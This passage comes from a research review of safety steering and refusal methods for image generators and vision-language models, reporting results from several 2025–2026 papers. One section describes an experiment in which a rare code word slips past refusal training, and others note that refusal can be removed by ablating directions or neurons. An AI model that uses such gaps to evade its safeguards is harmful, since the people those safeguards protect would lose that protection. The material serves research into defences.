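The gate $C$ is 1 if $\bar z$ resembles the activations of unsafe prompts and 0 otherwise. In the example, if $C = 0$ at $(1,4)$, the harmless activation does not change. $T$ is a small trained network that estimates the matching safe activation, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change.

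The network replaces the fixed vector because different unsafe activations may need to move in different directions. In one test on artificial data, the safe and unsafe points had the same average but were spread out differently. The difference in means was close to zero, so adding it had almost no effect, while the network learned to match the two distributions.

To train $T$, the researchers used pairs of similar prompts, one safe and one unsafe, covering 23 kinds of harmful content. The loss is

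$$\|z_s-T(z_u)\|+\lambda\,\|z_s-T(z_s)\|$$

where $z_u$ and $z_s$ are the unsafe and safe activations. The first term teaches the network to move unsafe activations to their safe counterparts. The second teaches it to leave safe ones alone.

The method reduced the share of unsafe pictures from 33.91% to 6.96% in Z-Image, a diffusion transformer, and from 31.74% to 4.78% in Infinity. A fixed vector reduced it to 9.57% in Z-Image and 12.17% in Infinity. The test had 230 prompts, so the two methods differed by six unsafe pictures on Z-Image, 16 compared with 22. Each method's results come from the best of several configurations.

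A fixed vector also did little harm to ordinary pictures in these tests. Their prompt-matching score fell by 0.01 on each model, slightly less than it fell with the new method on Z-Image. The gate may also matter less than the method's name suggests. The best configuration on Z-Image had no gate, presumably because the second term of the loss had already made the trained network selective.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues also steered the text encoder and the image-making part separately. They conclude that both need steering, but only their results on Infinity support this. Steering either part of Infinity alone left at least 30% of pictures unsafe. On Z-Image, steering the text encoder alone worked best (2.17% unsafe), and steering the image-making part alone did not help (35.65% unsafe). They acknowledge that steering does not remove the model's ability to make unsafe pictures and may fail on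 unfamiliar prompts.

A vector built from known kinds of harm may also fail on a new kind. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called SafeDIG. SafeDIG records the activations for matched safe and harmful prompts and subtracts the harmful from the safe. It then scores possible places to intervene, from the text encoder to the late blocks, by how stable their safety information is likely to be. At the chosen place, it trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences for six categories of harm. To adapt to a seventh, it keeps the autoencoder's encoder, which detects features, and retrains only the decoder, which turns features back into an activation.

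The last step changes the activation $a$ during generation in one of two ways:

$$\text{Blend: } a'=(1-\beta)\,a+\beta\,\hat a,\qquad \text{Repel: } a'=a-\gamma\,(\hat a_{\text{harm}}-a)$$

Blend moves the activation $a$ part of the way towards the autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat a$. Repel moves it away from $\hat a_{\text{harm}}$, a reconstruction that uses only the features linked to harm. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how far the activation moves.

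The researchers treated sexual content as the new category and generated ten pictures for each I2P prompt. SafeDIG reduced the share of prompts that produced at least one unsafe picture from 53.97% to 38.01% on FLUX.1, and from 77.79% to 55.36% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The share of all pictures that were unsafe fell from 24.74% to 11.51% on FLUX.1, and from 45.71% to 25.69% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. These reductions are useful, but more than half of the prompts still produced at least one unsafe picture on the second model.

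In a separate comparison on FLUX.1, steering where text and image information mix reduced the share of unsafe pictures to 18.93% after adaptation, while steering nearer the output left it almost unchanged at 24.40%. Xue and colleagues caution that the difference between a safe and a harmful prompt does not give a perfectly isolated safety vector. As in Conditioned Activation Transport, the difference reflects the content of two scenes, and neither method gives the generator a way to decline.

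### Refusal tied to a name

If a unified model has been trained to refuse, researchers can test whether its refusal covers everything it can draw. What the model can draw may differ widely from what it can describe in words. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-5 to reproduce nine film posters from memory and, separately, to describe them. The pictures failed about 6% of the requirements for an accurate copy, while the descriptions failed 45%. The researchers then trained two smaller unified models to draw 600 invented people from their names. Both models drew the faces accurately, but when asked about details such as eye colour, they did little better than guessing.

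The safety experiment used one of these smaller models, Janus-Pro, with pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for unsafe content. The researchers first taught the model to draw feet in response to a very rare expression. They then trained it to refuse requests that mentioned feet in ordinary words or deliberate misspellings, and to accept requests for other things. The refusal training never included the rare expression, which simulates a developer who does not know a code word that some users share.

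The trained models refused 89% of requests that named feet in the usual way, but only 24% of those that used the rare expression. They accepted all requests for safe concepts, so refusal had partly spread to the rare expression. Refusal rates varied a lot between the three training runs, but were lower for the rare expression in every run. The models could still draw feet when the researchers had them generate a picture directly, without first replying in words, so refusal training had not removed that ability.

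The result shows that refusal can depend on particular words rather than on what they refer to. Closed-form erasure has a similar weakness, because an edit computed from a concept's name can leave the model able to generate the concept from other wordings. But the researchers themselves created the link between the rare expression and the pictures, so the experiment does not show how often such gaps arise in ordinary training. It also does not show that the gap between drawing and describing is the cause, since a text-only model could also fail to refuse a code word missing from its safety training.

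In *From Latents to Wires*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe two edits to the text encoder of FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, an image generator that added clothing when prompted for nudity. The first edit caused the model to render the nudity, and the second suppressed it. The result comes from a single prompt, so it is only a hint that a text encoder can contain both a refusal-like behaviour and the concept that behaviour holds back.

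### Text-derived refusal for images

Many chat models now accept pictures and videos, but most of their safety training concerns text. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) tested whether a direction computed from text alone could make such models refuse harmful images. This is a refusal direction in the original sense, so strengthening it makes the model refuse.

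The direction transferred, but not selectively. Pictures of any kind tended to shift activations towards refusal, and steering at one layer of Gemma 3 made it refuse 96.4% of safe images. To correct for this, the researchers showed each model plain images in random colours and recorded the average activation, $\mu_{\text{neu}}$. Their method, MARS, subtracts this average from an activation $h$ before measuring how far it points towards refusal:

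$$s=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\hat d^{\top}(h-\mu_{\text{neu}})\big)\,\hat d,\qquad h'=h+\alpha s$$

Here $\hat d$ is the unit-length refusal direction, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose a safe image has a component of 6 along $\hat d$, an unsafe one 8, and the coloured images 7. Before the correction, both the safe and unsafe images appear to warrant refusal because their components are positive. Subtracting 7 gives −1 and 1, so the method changes only the unsafe image's activation. The affine account of refusal likewise does not assume that zero is the neutral value.

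The strength $\alpha$ scales the change so that its length equals the distance from the activation to the nearer of the two text averages. The correction therefore determines whether MARS intervenes, but not how far MARS moves the activation.

The table shows how often five models refused before and after the change. The task was to write a caption for images and to answer a harmless-looking question about unsafe footage for videos.

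| Model | Unsafe images, before | Unsafe images, after | Safe images, after | Unsafe videos, before | Unsafe videos, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% | 43.3% | 1.3% | – | – |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% | 68.1% | 7.3% | 28.8% | 69.2% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% | 70.4% | 10.3% | 4.7% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% | 78.5% | 2.2% | 28.8% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% | 51.1% | 0.6% | 26.2% | 78.2% |

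Every model refused more unsafe images, even though there were no harmful images to learn from, but Gemma 3 still captioned more than half of them. The effect transferred strongly to video in three models and weakly in InternVL 3.5. Without the correction from coloured images, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images. Qwen3.5's accuracy on a test of university-level questions with pictures fell from 50.8% to 38.2%, while the other four models' accuracy hardly changed.

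A text direction can cause a model to refuse images, but harmful images may not normally trigger refusal in the same way. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten models that read images and found that refusal depended mainly on the words. With a directly harmful question, most models refused about as often whether the picture was harmful, blank or missing. When harmful pictures were paired with a neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown, refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% across the models. The rates ranged from 62% to 100% when the picture contained the harmful request as written text.

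They conclude that refusal of harmful images is spread over at least 50 directions, compared with about five for text, but their evidence is weak. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing the best single direction for images lowered refusal by 30 percentage points, and removing 50 lowered it by 53. Removing one random direction lowered it by 5 points, and removing 50 random directions lowered it by 25. The chosen directions therefore lowered refusal by 25 points more than random ones when one was removed and 28 points more when 50 were, which is little evidence that refusal needs so many. For text, removing even 100 directions lowered refusal by only 7 points, so the test captured little of what controls it.

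A search for individual neurons (single numbers inside the network's layers) gave clearer results. Using harmful text, the researchers found 48 to 130 neurons per model that contributed to refusal. Fixing these at their average values for safe requests lowered refusal of directly harmful questions by an average of 43 points. Using harmful images, they found at most nine neurons per model, and fixing those changed refusal of the same questions by only about one point. When only the image was harmful, fixing the neurons found with harmful text still lowered refusal by an average of 20 points. Refusal of harmful images therefore seems to depend partly on the same neurons as refusal of harmful text, which may help explain why a direction computed from text can strengthen refusal of harmful images.
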